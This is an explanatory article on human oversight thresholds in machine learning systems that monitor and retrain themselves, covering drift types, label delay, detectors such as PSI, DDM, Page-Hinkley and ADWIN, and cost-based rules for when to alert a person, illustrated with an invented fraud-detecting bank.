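# Human oversight thresholds in systems that monitor and retrain themselves

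## How a system monitors and retrains itself, and where people fit in

A machine learning model is a program that finds patterns in past examples and applies them to new cases. A bank's model, for instance, uses the details of a card payment to estimate how likely the payment is to be fraudulent. Engineers fit the model to data from an earlier period and put it into service. Its answers then tend to get worse, because the model stays the same while customers pick up new habits, criminals change their methods, and other teams in the firm alter the databases it uses. Organisations that depend on such models often add software that measures the model's performance, fits a new version when a measurement leaves a set range, and warns a person when this doesn't seem to help.

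*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 academic and industry sources and divides monitoring into six stages: define what to watch, observe it, detect a problem, notify somebody, analyse the cause and respond. Software does most of the observing, detecting and notifying, while people still do much of the configuring, investigating and responding. The evidence that these methods and tools work is thin, since of the 78 sources that presented one, 45 offered no formal evaluation and only nine tested it in live production.

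Firms automate the work partly for speed. Tax, de Vries and colleagues (2021), of the travel site Booking.com, write in *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* that fraudsters change their attacks almost constantly, so fraud models need frequent retraining and the safety checks on each release have to be quick and automatic. Scale is another reason. Shankar and Parameswaran (2021), in *Towards Observability for Production Machine Learning Pipelines*, describe a firm whose mobile app runs about 20 prediction tasks, each with a model that reads some 10,000 input columns, far more than a team could watch by eye. Staff also cost money, and checking routine numbers every night takes them away from other work. But retraining too often uses up computing and engineering effort and carries operational risk, according to *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026).

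### The loop in order

Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, give the loop in its barest form. The model predicts, the system later receives the true answer and computes the error, and the example goes into an update of the model. A system in commercial service adds limits and tests, and runs roughly like this:

1. The model now in service, the incumbent, makes predictions.
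2. The system measures itself: the inputs it receives, the predictions it gives and, where the true answers have arrived, its errors. Statistical tests called detectors signal when one of these quantities has changed.
3. It compares the measurements with boundaries, which are limits set in advance. The number at which a boundary lies is its threshold.
4. It then continues as before, warns a person, retrains, or rolls back to an earlier model that is known to work. Passing the decision to a person with a warning is called escalation.
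5. If it has retrained, the new model is only a candidate. It must pass an approval gate, which may be a test or a human decision, and it often serves a small share of live traffic first (a canary release) before it replaces the incumbent.

Some systems retrain without first detecting a change. *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, distinguishes active adaptation, where a detected change starts the retraining, from passive adaptation, where the model takes in new examples continuously or on a schedule. Active adaptation suits abrupt changes, and passive adaptation suits slow ones. Other designs add a check between detection and retraining. In *A Multi-Criteria Automated MLOps Pipeline for Cost-Effective Cloud-Based Classifier Retraining* (2025), the software compares the expected improvement with the computing cost before it starts retraining.

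### One fraud model, a normal week and a bad week

The bank in this example is invented, but its setting follows the card-fraud system that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe. That system has five layers: checks at the payment terminal, rules that block obvious frauds, rules that score suspicious payments, the model, and human investigators who telephone cardholders. Only the last layer needs people while it runs. Frauds make up about 0.2% of payments in the researchers' data.

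Suppose the bank handles 500,000 payments a day, about 1,000 of them fraudulent, and its investigators have time to check 200 cards. Every night the system computes three numbers. The first is alert precision, the share of checked cards that turn out to be compromised. It is normally 40%, and its boundary is 30% on a seven-day average. The second is a score for how far the day's payments differ from the training data, and the system retrains if this score exceeds 0.25. The third is the share of payments with an empty field, and the system warns an engineer if this share exceeds 1%.

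In a normal week, the input score reaches 0.26 on Thursday night, after customers have spent two months moving from shops to online purchases. The system trains a candidate model on recent payments with recorded outcomes. On payments held back for testing, the candidate finds more of the frauds than the current model does, so it handles 5% of traffic on Friday and all of it from Saturday. The engineer on duty receives a notice and could stop the release, but she has no reason to.

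In the bad week, a database job fails on Sunday night. The job attaches each cardholder's average spending to every payment, and for half the cards it now writes zero. On Monday night the input score jumps to 0.6, but the count of empty fields stays the same because a field containing zero isn't empty. The system retrains, and the training job reads the same broken table, so the candidate learns to work without average spending. It beats the incumbent in the test and in the canary release, since both models receive the same zeros. The engineer sees a better score and lets it through.

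Daily precision has meanwhile dropped to about 20%, but the drop is not clear in the seven-day average until Thursday night, when the average falls just below 29%. The system rolls back to the earlier model. That model also receives zeros, and the average is even lower on Friday night. The system then escalates for the first time. On Saturday morning an engineer traces the fault to the failed job, a colleague repairs it, and the earlier model works as before.

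Another problem that week didn't show up in any measurement. A gang began charging stolen cards nine euros each at an ordinary-looking online shop. The model gave these payments low fraud scores, so investigators never called the cardholders. The first complaints came a month later, when people read their statements.

### Three kinds of drift, and corrupted data

Drift is a change over time in the data a model meets, or in the relation between inputs and correct answers. Write X for the inputs and Y for the correct answer. Gama and colleagues define drift between two times as any difference in the joint distribution P(X, Y), the probability of each combination of input and answer. This distribution factors in two ways:

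P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) P(X) = P(X | Y) P(Y)

Each kind of drift changes one factor and leaves the other unchanged. The definitions here follow *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that estimates what students know.

- Covariate shift is a change in the inputs, P(X), while P(Y | X) stays the same. The bank's customers moved online, but a given payment was as likely to be fraudulent as before.
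- Label shift is a change in how common each answer is, P(Y), while P(X | Y) stays the same. Fraud might double before Christmas although each fraud looks like the old ones.
- Concept drift is a change in P(Y | X), the relation between input and answer. A nine-euro payment at an ordinary shop used to be harmless and is now often a theft.

Gama and colleagues illustrate concept drift with a reader of property news who has been looking for a flat. Once the reader buys one and starts planning a holiday, articles on holiday homes become relevant and articles on dwellings stop being relevant, though the articles themselves have not changed. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* uses "concept drift" only for cases where the distribution of the inputs stays the same, while Gama and colleagues also include cases where it changes. They also note that a system needs to adapt only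 to changes that affect its predictions, and that a single odd reading is an outlier and does not require adaptation.

Drift also has different causes. Tax and colleagues separate adversarial drift, where fraudsters alter an attack until it gets through, from natural drift among honest customers. They add that the firm itself can cause drift. For example, a better fraud check at login changes which fraudsters reach the payment page, and so changes the payment model's data.

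Corrupted data differs from drift because the world has stayed the same but the record of it is wrong. Shankar and Parameswaran give the example of an engineer who switches to a better maps service that returns kilometres to a model that takes miles. Data can also go stale, as when a job stops running and the model keeps reading old values. They write that retraining can fix slow drift, but silent errors like these need an engineer at once.

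A real change in behavior and a data error can look identical from the inputs alone. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, show this with a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded activity falls if people listen less, which means more of them will leave, but it falls equally if a failed table join fills their play counts with zeros, even though nothing about the subscribers has changed.

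Their experiment measured how much error results from assuming the wrong cause for a change in inputs. They estimated the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, by reweighting old cases with known answers to match the new inputs, a method that assumes the population has changed. When listeners' behaviour had changed, the estimate was off by 0.01. When a simulated join failure had zeroed half the rows, it was off by 0.16, worse than the 0.09 error from assuming that nothing had happened. A method that assumes a recording fault was off by 0.05 on the join failure and by 0.41 on the change in behaviour. These were simulated faults in one dataset, but the reason for the errors is general and also explains what went wrong at the invented bank. A rule to retrain whenever inputs change assumes a cause that no one can confirm from the inputs.

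### Label delay

The most direct way to check whether a model still works is to count its mistakes, which requires the correct answers, called labels. Label delay is the time between a prediction and learning whether it was right. Tax and colleagues report that in fraud detection, an investigation takes minutes to days, and outside reports, such as notices from card issuers, take days to weeks. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, puts the delay at 30 to 180 days for fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer credit, where a loan has to run its course.

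The labels that come early are also a skewed sample. Investigators look only at payments the model flags as suspicious, so their findings cover few of the frauds it misses. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues report that payments nobody disputes count as genuine by default after a set period, for example a month. A theft that the model misses and the cardholder doesn't notice therefore enters the training data as an honest purchase. Payments that the system blocks automatically never get a reliable label. Tax and colleagues mention that a firm can remedy this by approving a small random share of payments whatever their score, but the firm then knowingly lets some fraud through.

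While it waits, a system can monitor only its inputs and its own predictions. Solozobov tested this kind of monitoring on 1.37 million loans from the lender Lending Club. He ran four monitors that need no labels and simulated concept drift by changing the answers but not the inputs. None of the monitors' readings changed. This was certain in advance, because monitors that don't use the answers can't respond to a change in them alone. For the same reason, no threshold the bank might have set on its inputs could have caught the nine-euro thefts. The test doesn't measure how often drift leaves the inputs completely unchanged.

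### Four jobs that people may keep

People can have four jobs in this loop: setting the boundaries, permitting a retrain, approving a release and handling warnings. Each job can be arranged in one of three ways. With a human in the loop, the system waits for a person's decision before it acts. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With people out of the loop, it acts and nobody can intervene.

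*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes the first two by what happens if the person does nothing. If nothing goes ahead, the person is in the loop, even if their approval is routine. If the system proceeds anyway, the person is on the loop. A release that needs an engineer's approval and one that an engineer has two hours to veto look similar on a screen, but if the engineer is asleep, the first is held and the second goes out.

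| Job | In the loop | On the loop | Out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the boundaries | A person chooses every threshold | The system adjusts thresholds; a person can overrule it | The system adjusts thresholds unreviewed |
| Permitting a retrain | Retraining waits for consent | Retraining starts; a person can stop it | Retraining starts and finishes unattended |
| Approving a release | The candidate waits for a signature | The candidate goes live unless a person objects | Passing the tests is enough |
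| Handling warnings | The system stays in a safe mode until a person decides | The system applies its own remedy; a person can change it | The warning goes into a log |

Setting thresholds is the job that people most clearly keep. Naveed and colleagues treat the choice as dependent on the organisation's goals and circumstances, which no statistical test can supply. The role is unusual because the person acts long before the event. Baum and Laux call it "anticipatory" and count it as a form of being on the loop, since it shapes later decisions without intervening in any one of them. The person who chose 0.25 for the bank was in the loop for that choice but was not involved when the system applied it.

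Approaches to retraining and release span the full range in the table. *ChequeMark* (2026), a fraud detector for business deposits made after banking hours, proposes a procedure, not yet deployed, in which crossing a threshold raises an alert and retraining begins only after the relevant stakeholders approve. In *SmartMLOps Studio* (2025), a design for a programming tool, crossing a threshold leads to retraining, re-evaluation and release "without manual intervention". In *A Multi-Criteria Automated MLOps Pipeline for Cost-Effective Cloud-Based Classifier Retraining*, stakeholders "automatically review" the candidate before release, a phrase that leaves it unclear whether release has to wait for a person's review.

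Warnings allow a more gradual response. Solozobov proposes escalating in steps: sending more cases to manual review, adopting a more cautious lending or payment policy, convening the committee responsible for the model, and finally a full rollback. A system can also switch to a safe fallback, such as declining to predict, while people look for the cause.

A firm need not choose the same form for all four jobs. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that asks its driver to confirm each lane change, picks its own route unless the driver overrules it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene, though the driver may have set how sensitive the brakes are. The choice can depend on timing and on the stakes. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) recommends a human in the loop where decisions are far apart in time, and a human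 on the loop where people may be too slow. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) advises requiring individual approval above a certain value or where the people affected are vulnerable, with lighter supervision elsewhere.

The invented bank had people in the loop for boundaries, out of the loop for retraining and on the loop for releases. They were also on the loop for warnings, but became involved late because the system tried its own remedies first. If retraining had needed consent, an engineer would have had to look at Monday's overnight jump from a normal score to 0.6, a strangely sudden change across half a million payments. She might then have called the database team on Tuesday morning, four days sooner. She might also have consented without looking any further, as she did with the release.

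## What the system can measure about itself

The hypothetical bank computes three numbers every night. Two need only the payment data, but the third, alert precision, has to wait for investigators to review the alerts. The data a measurement needs largely determines how soon it reacts and which failures it can show.

| Signal | What it needs | How soon it reacts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
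| Input statistics | Incoming data | As soon as enough cases arrive | Changes in the relation between inputs and answers |
| Predictions and confidence | The model's outputs | As soon as enough cases arrive | Confident mistakes; shifts that cancel out |
| Accuracy | Correct answers | After the label delay | Mistakes whose answers never arrive |
| Calibration | Many correct answers | After the label delay, often later | Errors that average out |
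| Subgroup results | Correct answers and group membership | Later still for small groups | Groups that nobody defined |
| Business outcomes | Sales, losses, complaints | Days to years | The cause of the change |

Input statistics include averages, counts of empty fields and comparisons between today's data and the training data. Like the music service's play counts, they show that something has changed but not why. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from credit scorecards, which are models that turn a borrower's details into a probability of default. If a new lender runs credit enquiries on the whole population for its advertising, everyone appears riskier, though their actual risk hasn't changed.

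The model's outputs are available just as early. A monitor can track the average score, the share of cases with low confidence, or the whole distribution of scores. du Pisanie and colleagues point out that the average can stay the same when two attributes change, if one pushes applicants towards lower predicted risk and the other towards higher risk. Tracking low-confidence cases misses the mistakes a model makes with high confidence, as it did with the nine-euro thefts.

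The label delay postpones any measure of accuracy by the same amount. Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, measured this with a concept drift detector on simulated data. With immediate labels, the detector signalled 1,300 cases after the change. When labels arrived 1,000 cases late, it signalled after 2,300 cases, and when they arrived 2,000 cases late, it signalled after 3,300. Forecasting systems need no investigators, because the true values arrive on their own, but they still have to wait for those values. Kwak, Jung and Park (2027), in *Pseudo-Label-Triggered Retraining from Forecast Errors for Online Time Series Forecasting*, propose a retraining trigger that uses a forecast's error only once the whole forecast period has ended. For a forecast of 96 hourly values, that takes four days.

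Calibration is the match between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, a lender takes on 100 customers with an average predicted default risk of 5%, so about five should default within the 12-month outcome period. With so few customers, the standard deviation from chance is about 2.2 defaults, and even nine defaults would be weak evidence against the model. With 10,000 customers, the lender expects 500 defaults with a standard deviation of about 22, so 600 would be strong evidence of poor calibration. A well-calibrated model can still be useless, because one that assigned every customer a 5% risk would pass this check without helping the lender choose between them.

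Engineers can compute any of these measures separately for subgroups, such as regions, age bands or types of payment, but small subgroups take longer to measure. A subgroup that makes up 2% of cases reaches 1,000 cases only after the system has processed 50,000.

Business outcomes, such as sales or losses, measure the whole process, not just the model. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, a marketing scorecard's inputs and outputs stay stable, but the agent who makes the sales calls also affects the result. The firm could tell from a fall in sales that something was wrong, but not whether to retrain the model or the agent.

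### The population stability index

The most widely used input statistic in credit risk is the population stability index (PSI). An analyst sorts cases into categories and compares each category's share now, p, with its share when the model was built, q:

PSI = Σ (p − q) ln(p / q)

The sum runs over all categories, and the index is zero if no share has changed. Suppose the invented bank's input score is a PSI with two categories, purchases in shops and purchases online. If the share of purchases made in shops falls from 60% to 35%, the shop term is (0.35 − 0.60) ln(0.35/0.60), or 0.135. The online term is 0.121, and the total of about 0.26 is just above the bank's threshold of 0.25.

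The cut-offs for the population stability index (PSI) are customary. A PSI below 0.1 calls for no action, a value between 0.1 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and a value above 0.25 may mean rebuilding the model. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces these numbers to Lewis, who named the index in 1994 and did not tie the cut-offs to a sample size or a defined size of shift. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, uses a different upper cut-off of 0.2.

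Potgieter and colleagues tested the 0.25 rule by simulating a million datasets at each of several sample sizes. With ten equal categories and no change in the population, the index exceeded 0.25 in about 24% of samples of 50 cases and 0.9% of samples of 100. When they simulated a moderate change, with a true index of 0.1, it exceeded 0.25 in 55% of samples of 50 and 0.03% of samples of 500. They count the 0.03% as a failure to detect the change. This is less persuasive than the false alarms, because an accurate measurement of a true value of 0.1 should stay below 0.25.

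For a bank with 500,000 payments a day, chance has little effect on the population stability index (PSI). With ten categories and no real change, the expected PSI is about 0.00002. The cut-off of 0.25 is therefore purely a judgement about how much change is too much, and it has no established link to lost accuracy.

In a large sample, an ordinary significance test can flag a change that few lenders would care about. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, an attribute splits 50–50 in the original data and 50.5–49.5 in a new sample of 100,000. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, gives a p-value of 0.15% and so rejects stability. Potgieter and colleagues instead ask the user to state the largest tolerable change in any category, such as five percentage points. They then derive a cut-off from that tolerance, the sample size and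 the number of categories. The user still has to choose the tolerance, which ought to depend on the consequences of errors.

### Which tests catch which shifts

PSI suits tables with a few categories, but images have thousands of input values. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) ran an early systematic comparison of ways to detect changes in image data. They altered the test sets of two standard collections, one of handwritten digits and one of small photographs, by adding noise, rotating and shifting images, removing examples of one class, or making tiny changes designed to fool a classifier. They then compressed each image into a short list of numbers in several ways, and tested whether the altered sets differed statistically from the originals.

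The best method overall represented each image by the classifier's own output probabilities. It ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each class's probability, with a stricter significance level to allow for the number of tests. It detected 47% of the simulated shifts with 100 images, 70% with 1,000 and 79% with 10,000. The method is useful for a self-monitoring system because the model already produces these probabilities.

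Within these averages, detection rates varied widely by type of shift. With 1,000 images, the method detected strong rotations and displacements 97% of the time and the removal of examples from one class 40% of the time. It detected faint noise in only 10% of runs even with 10,000 images. Detection also depended on the share of images affected. With 100 images, the method detected 64% of shifts when the researchers altered every image and 25% when they altered one in ten. Increasing the sample to 10,000 images raised the latter rate only to 66%. The researchers also found that some detectable shifts did not harm accuracy, which affects how a system should respond to an alarm.

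These tests compare two fixed batches of data. A deployed system receives cases one after another and has to decide repeatedly whether the latest ones differ. Several detectors do this by tracking the model's mistakes as they occur.

### DDM: a warning level and a drift level

Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*, introduced the Drift Detection Method (DDM) in 2004. It relies on the fact that a learning model's error rate should fall or stay level as long as the world stays the same. It works as follows:

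1. After each labelled case, compute the error rate so far, p, and its standard deviation, s = √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of cases.
2. If p + s is the lowest value yet, store the pair as p_min and s_min.
3. If p + s reaches p_min + 2 s_min, the method is at its warning level. Start saving cases.
4. If p + s reaches p_min + 3 s_min, declare drift and fit a new model to the cases saved since the warning. If the error falls back first, treat the warning as a false alarm.

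If a model has an error rate of 10% over 1,000 cases, the standard deviation of that rate is √(0.1 × 0.9/1,000), or about 0.95 percentage points. This puts the warning level near 11.9% and the drift level near 12.8%. If the error rate on new cases then doubles to 20%, the overall rate climbs slowly because the 1,000 earlier cases still count. With errors arriving at exactly the average pace, the warning comes after about 110 new cases and the drift signal after about 240. The overall error rate is only about 11.9% at the drift signal, because the method compares the sum of the error rate and its standard deviation (p + s) with the drift level.

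The warning in this design marks where the new training data should begin, so that the replacement model learns only from recent cases. It does not go to a person. An operator could attach a message to it, but the thresholds of two and three standard deviations were chosen as confidence levels of about 95% and 99%, without considering an engineer's time.

DDM has two weaknesses that follow from its formula. It compares current performance with the best result on record, so a lucky early stretch can set a standard that normal performance later fails to meet. And its error rate covers the model's whole history, so a long good record dilutes new mistakes. After 100,000 cases at a 10% error rate, the same doubling takes about 1,900 new cases to produce a drift signal.

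### Page-Hinkley and ADWIN

The Page-Hinkley test adds up excess errors. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026), a framework for choosing a response to drift, traces it to work by Page in 1954. Let x be 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer, and let x̄ be the average of x so far. The test keeps a running sum and the lowest value that this sum has reached:

m_t = Σ (x_i − x̄_i − δ), for i = 1 to t

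M_t = the smallest of m_1, ..., m_t

It signals when m_t − M_t > λ. The allowance δ makes the sum drift downwards while the error rate is stable, and λ is the amount of excess error that the user will accept before a signal. With δ at 0.01 and λ at 50, a doubling of the error rate from 10% to 20% produces a signal after about 780 cases if the model has already handled 1,000. Lowering λ to 10 would cut this to about 120 cases, but by a rough calculation, chance runs of mistakes would then cause a false alarm every few thousand cases. A lasting rise smaller than δ, such as from 10% to 10.8%, doesn't accumulate in the sum.

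ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, discards old data when they no longer match the new. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, designed it so that the user need not guess in advance how quickly the world changes. It keeps a window of recent results and tries many ways of cutting it into an older part with n₀ cases and a newer part with n₁ cases. If the two average error rates differ by more than ε, it signals a change and drops old cases. A common form of the limit is:

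ε = √((2/m) σ² ln(2/δ′)) + (2/(3m)) ln(2/δ′), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

Here σ² is the variance of the results in the window. The user sets δ, the tolerated risk of a false alarm, which is unrelated to the allowance δ in Page-Hinkley. Common software divides δ by the logarithm of the window's length to get δ′, because a longer window can be split in more places. The limit is large when either part of the window is short and shrinks as cases arrive.

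The table applies the formulas to the same doubling of the error rate, assuming errors arrive at exactly the average rate. Page-Hinkley uses the settings above, and ADWIN uses δ = 0.002.

| Detector | New cases until a signal, after 1,000 earlier cases | After 100,000 earlier cases |
|---|---|---|
| DDM, warning | 110 | 960 |
| DDM, drift | 240 | 1,900 |
| Page-Hinkley | 780 | 560 |
| ADWIN | 450 | 280 |

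Other settings would change the figures, but DDM's design makes it react quickly while a model is new and slowly once the model has a long record. For a team that learns the correct answers for 200 cases a day, the difference between 280 and 1,900 cases is about eight days, in addition to the label delay.

### How the detectors compare in tests

In their original tests, Gama, Medas and colleagues found that DDM cut a neural network's final error from 48.9% to 1.9% on one artificial dataset with an abrupt change. It raised no alarm on census data from a single point in time. Later comparisons are less favourable to DDM, and their results conflict.

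Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) ran ten detectors on 16 datasets with default settings in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*. ADWIN found the most drifts and was among the fastest, but raised more false alarms. DDM and Page-Hinkley raised few false alarms but reacted slowly. Oda, by contrast, found that DDM at its default settings raised an alarm in 80% of runs in which nothing had changed.

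False-alarm rates probably differ between models because drift detectors monitor a model's mistakes, which follow different patterns in different models. On one dataset, Iovine and colleagues recorded an average of about 238,000 cases between false alarms when DDM monitored a simple probabilistic classifier, and about 1,400 when it monitored a decision tree. A published false-alarm rate is therefore a poor guide to the rate for a different model, so a team has to measure the rate on its own model.

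In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) shuffled seven real datasets to remove any existing drift, then introduced changes at known points. They ranked 14 detectors by a score that combines missed drifts with false alarms and counts a late detection as a miss. SEED and STEPD, two lesser-known methods, did best overall. ADWIN ranked near the top when some kinds of case became rarer and in the middle when the labels changed. Page-Hinkley was among the worst in nearly every test, even after tuning, which fits the slowness that Iovine and colleagues observed. Most detectors did worse on gradual changes than on abrupt ones. The test assumed that every label arrives immediately, so it overstates how well all detectors that depend on labels would perform when labels arrive late.

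Oda also proposes a monitor that separately estimates how much the inputs have changed and how much the relation between inputs and answers has changed (concept drift). In 40 simulated runs, it made no errors and labelled every change with the right type. However, Oda designed both the monitor and the test, and 40 runs without an error are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 9%. The monitor also still needs labels to detect concept drift.

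### Blind spots

Some changes do not affect input statistics, as in Solozobov's test on loans. Cerqueira and colleagues simulated another such change by relabeling the cases of one class without changing their inputs. A detector that monitors only inputs had an average rank of 13.1 out of 14 on this test, although it ranked first when the researchers scrambled the order of the input columns. Statistics computed column by column can also miss a change in the relation between two columns. For example, if large payments move from old customers to new ones, the distribution of amounts and the share of new customers may both stay the same.

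An average can hide harm to a small group. Suppose the error rate for 2% of customers rises from 10% to 30%. The overall rate rises only from 10% to 10.4%, which would not bring DDM to its warning level in the worked example. Monitoring the group separately would reveal the change, but slowly, and only if someone had defined the group beforehand. Rabanser and colleagues found low detection rates for shifts that affect one image in ten, which suggests that tests on the inputs have the same difficulty.

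A system also cannot detect behaviour that nobody chose to measure. Lenders often define default as three missed payments in 12 months, according to du Pisanie and colleagues. Under that definition, a borrower who misses two payments every year counts as a success, and a model that leads more people to do this will look accurate. The bank's alert precision covers only flagged cards, so it could improve even while the model missed more thefts, if the model flagged only the most obvious thefts.

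The last kind of error a monitor can miss comes from data or code it shares with the model. The invented bank's broken spending table was an example of shared data. Shared code can cause the same problem. If one function converts currencies for both the model and the monitor, a mistake in it changes both the predictions and the figures used to check them, so the two still agree. The mistake would not affect a comparison with an independent record, such as the card network's own totals.

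Retraining can create this dependence. After an alarm, Oda's monitor takes the most recent data as its new reference, which makes sense if the world has really changed. If the invented bank's system did the same after Monday's retraining, it would treat the zeros as normal. Tuesday's input score would fall from 0.6 to almost 0, and Saturday's repair would set off the next alarm.

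## Where to set the boundary that calls a person

To decide when a detector's signal should bring in a person, a firm has to know how much it costs to involve that person and how much damage they could prevent.

Let p be the probability of a real fault, given everything the system has measured. Let C be the cost of calling a person, and L the loss that the person would avert if the fault is real. Without a call, the firm can expect to lose pL that it could have saved. With a call, it pays C whether or not there is a fault. A call is therefore worthwhile when

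pL > C, or equivalently p > C/L

L is usually smaller than the total damage. If nobody can repair a database before Monday, a call on Saturday prevents only the damage a temporary fix would prevent. If the system will check again in an hour and would find the fault then, the call prevents about one hour's loss. C includes the engineer's time and the work the call interrupts.

Suppose each stolen card that the invented bank's investigators catch saves $100. In the bad week, alert precision fell from 40% to 20%, so 200 daily checks caught 40 stolen cards instead of 80, and the bank lost an extra $4,000 a day. Calling a person on Tuesday instead of Saturday would have prevented four days of these losses, or $16,000. If a call costs $200, the bank should have called once the probability of a fault passed 200/16,000, or about 1.3%. The overnight jump in the input score to 0.6 made a fault much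 more likely than that.

### Why most alarms are false

The rule depends on p, and p is often far lower than a detector's accuracy suggests. Take a system that checks itself every hour and has a real fault in one hour of 1,000. The check detects 95% of faults and raises a false alarm in 2% of the hours without one. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an alarm is real is

(0.001 × 0.95) / (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.02) ≈ 4.5%

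A week has 168 hours, so the model gives about 3.4 false alarms a week and one real alarm about every six weeks. At $200 a review, the firm spends about $4,400 on reviews for each real fault it finds, so calling a person on every alarm saves money only if the person prevents more than that in losses per fault. A firm with 20 such models would get 67 false alarms a week.

The table shows how the result changes with the quality of the check.

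| Faults detected | False alarms per fault-free hour | Share of alarms that are real | False alarms a week | Loss a call must avert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2% | 4.5% | 3.4 | $4,400 |
| 100% | 2% | 4.8% | 3.4 | $4,200 |
| 95% | 0.2% | 32% | 0.34 | $620 |
| 70% | 0.2% | 26% | 0.34 | $770 |

Cutting false alarms tenfold makes each call about seven times as valuable, while detecting every fault barely helps. Even a check that misses 30% of faults gives more useful alarms than the original if it raises few false ones, though the firm also bears the cost of the faults the check misses.

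Axelsson made this argument about software that detects break-ins to computer systems in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999). He imagined a site that produces a million log records a day, of which 20 belong to break-ins. Even if the software caught every break-in and raised only one false alarm per 100,000 harmless records, a third of its alarms would be false. At one per 1,000, about 98% would be false, and he expected that by then nobody would react to an alarm. He assumed these frequencies, but the same arithmetic applies wherever faults are rare and checks are frequent.

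The figure of 4.5% is an average over all alarms. An extreme reading is more likely to indicate a real fault than one just past the threshold, so the threshold belongs where the weakest alarm still pays for itself. If p₀ is the share of hours with a fault, a reading x justifies a call when

P(x | fault) / P(x | no fault) > ((1 − p₀) / p₀) × C / (L − C)

With p₀ at one in 1,000, C at $200 and L at $20,000, the right-hand side is about 10, so the reading has to be about ten times as likely during a fault as at other times. If L is only $2,000, it has to be 111 times as likely. Both p₀ and L are hard to estimate for faults that have seldom happened, but a firm can still work out the loss that its present threshold implies. If it pays for 3.4 false alarms a week, it is acting as though each fault it finds would have cost more than $4,400.

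### Boundaries on harm instead of change

If a shift in the data leaves the model's predictions as good as before, a person has no loss to prevent, so L is zero and the rule never justifies a call, however certain the shift is. Many input monitors would still call a person, because they test for any change in the inputs.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, propose to warn only when the model's risk has risen by more than a tolerated amount. Risk here means the expected loss per case, which for a simple classifier is its error rate. The procedure has four steps:

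1. Measure the model's error on labelled cases held back from training, and compute an upper bound on its true error under the original conditions.
2. Choose a tolerance ε, for example five percentage points.
3. As labels arrive from live use, keep computing a lower bound on the live error.
4. Warn when the lower bound on the live error exceeds the upper bound on the original error plus ε.

The two bounds account for random variation in both samples. If the live error stays within the tolerance, the probability that the system ever raises a false alarm, however long it runs, is at most δ, which the user sets. By contrast, the hourly check in the example above would raise about 175 false alarms a year.

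This guarantee needs a bound that allows for repeated checking. An ordinary 90% lower bound on an average is wrong 10% of the time if computed once, but the chance of at least one error grows when a system recomputes it after every case. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated data with a constant mean of 0.6 and recomputed an ordinary bound as the sample grew to 1,000. The share of runs in which the bound had been wrong at least once soon passed 10%. They use confidence sequences instead, which hold at all sample sizes simultaneously and kept the share within 10%. Splitting the 10% among the checks would also control false alarms, but it would make the bound wider and so delay real warnings.

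The researchers tested the method on handwritten digits, using a network trained on clean images and a tolerance of ten points. The harm varied widely between distortions. Only shifting the digits sideways or up and down was consistently harmful, although to a person it looks like the mildest change. In a second test, the model gave a set of possible labels for each photograph, and the researchers measured how often the set left out the right one. Only the thickest of three levels of fog consistently pushed this rate past the tolerance. A monitor that checked only the images might well have reacted to all three levels.

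Establishing with confidence that a model has become harmful takes many labels. In one of the simulations, 1,000 held-back cases left a margin of about 2.5 points on the original error. Suppose a model's measured error was 10%, the tolerance is five points, and the live error doubles to 20%. The system warns a person once the lower bound on the live error passes 17.5%, the sum of the measured error, the margin and the tolerance. Even an ordinary bound computed once would need about 1,000 live labels to pass that threshold, and a bound that is valid at all times needs more. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that the expected delay of a related method depends inversely on the increase in loss, so on average it detects the most harmful shifts soonest.

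The method has other limits. It needs true labels, although they may arrive late, and a loss with a known maximum. An error rate qualifies, but a loss measured in money may not unless the firm caps it. When the data drift gradually, the test follows the average error since monitoring began, so a long good record dilutes recent mistakes, as it does in DDM. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every time point and warning when any of the tests signals. This weakens the guarantee, so that false alarms come at least 1/δ checks apart on average. A firm that checks hourly and wants at most about one false alarm a year would have to set δ near 0.0001.

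Some newer methods try to detect harm without labels. Solozobov describes one by Amoukou and colleagues from 2024, which trains a second model to estimate the first model's errors. This can help when the inputs shift towards cases where the first model has always made more errors. But an estimator that uses only inputs and predictions still misses pure concept drift. Solozobov also objects that these methods produce only a statistical signal and leave the response to somebody else.

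### A system that must show it is safe

*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) describes Drift2Act, a system that obtains labels for a few randomly chosen recent cases and uses them to compute an upper bound on the current error rate. If the bound is above a set limit, the system stops predicting and hands cases to a fallback such as human review.

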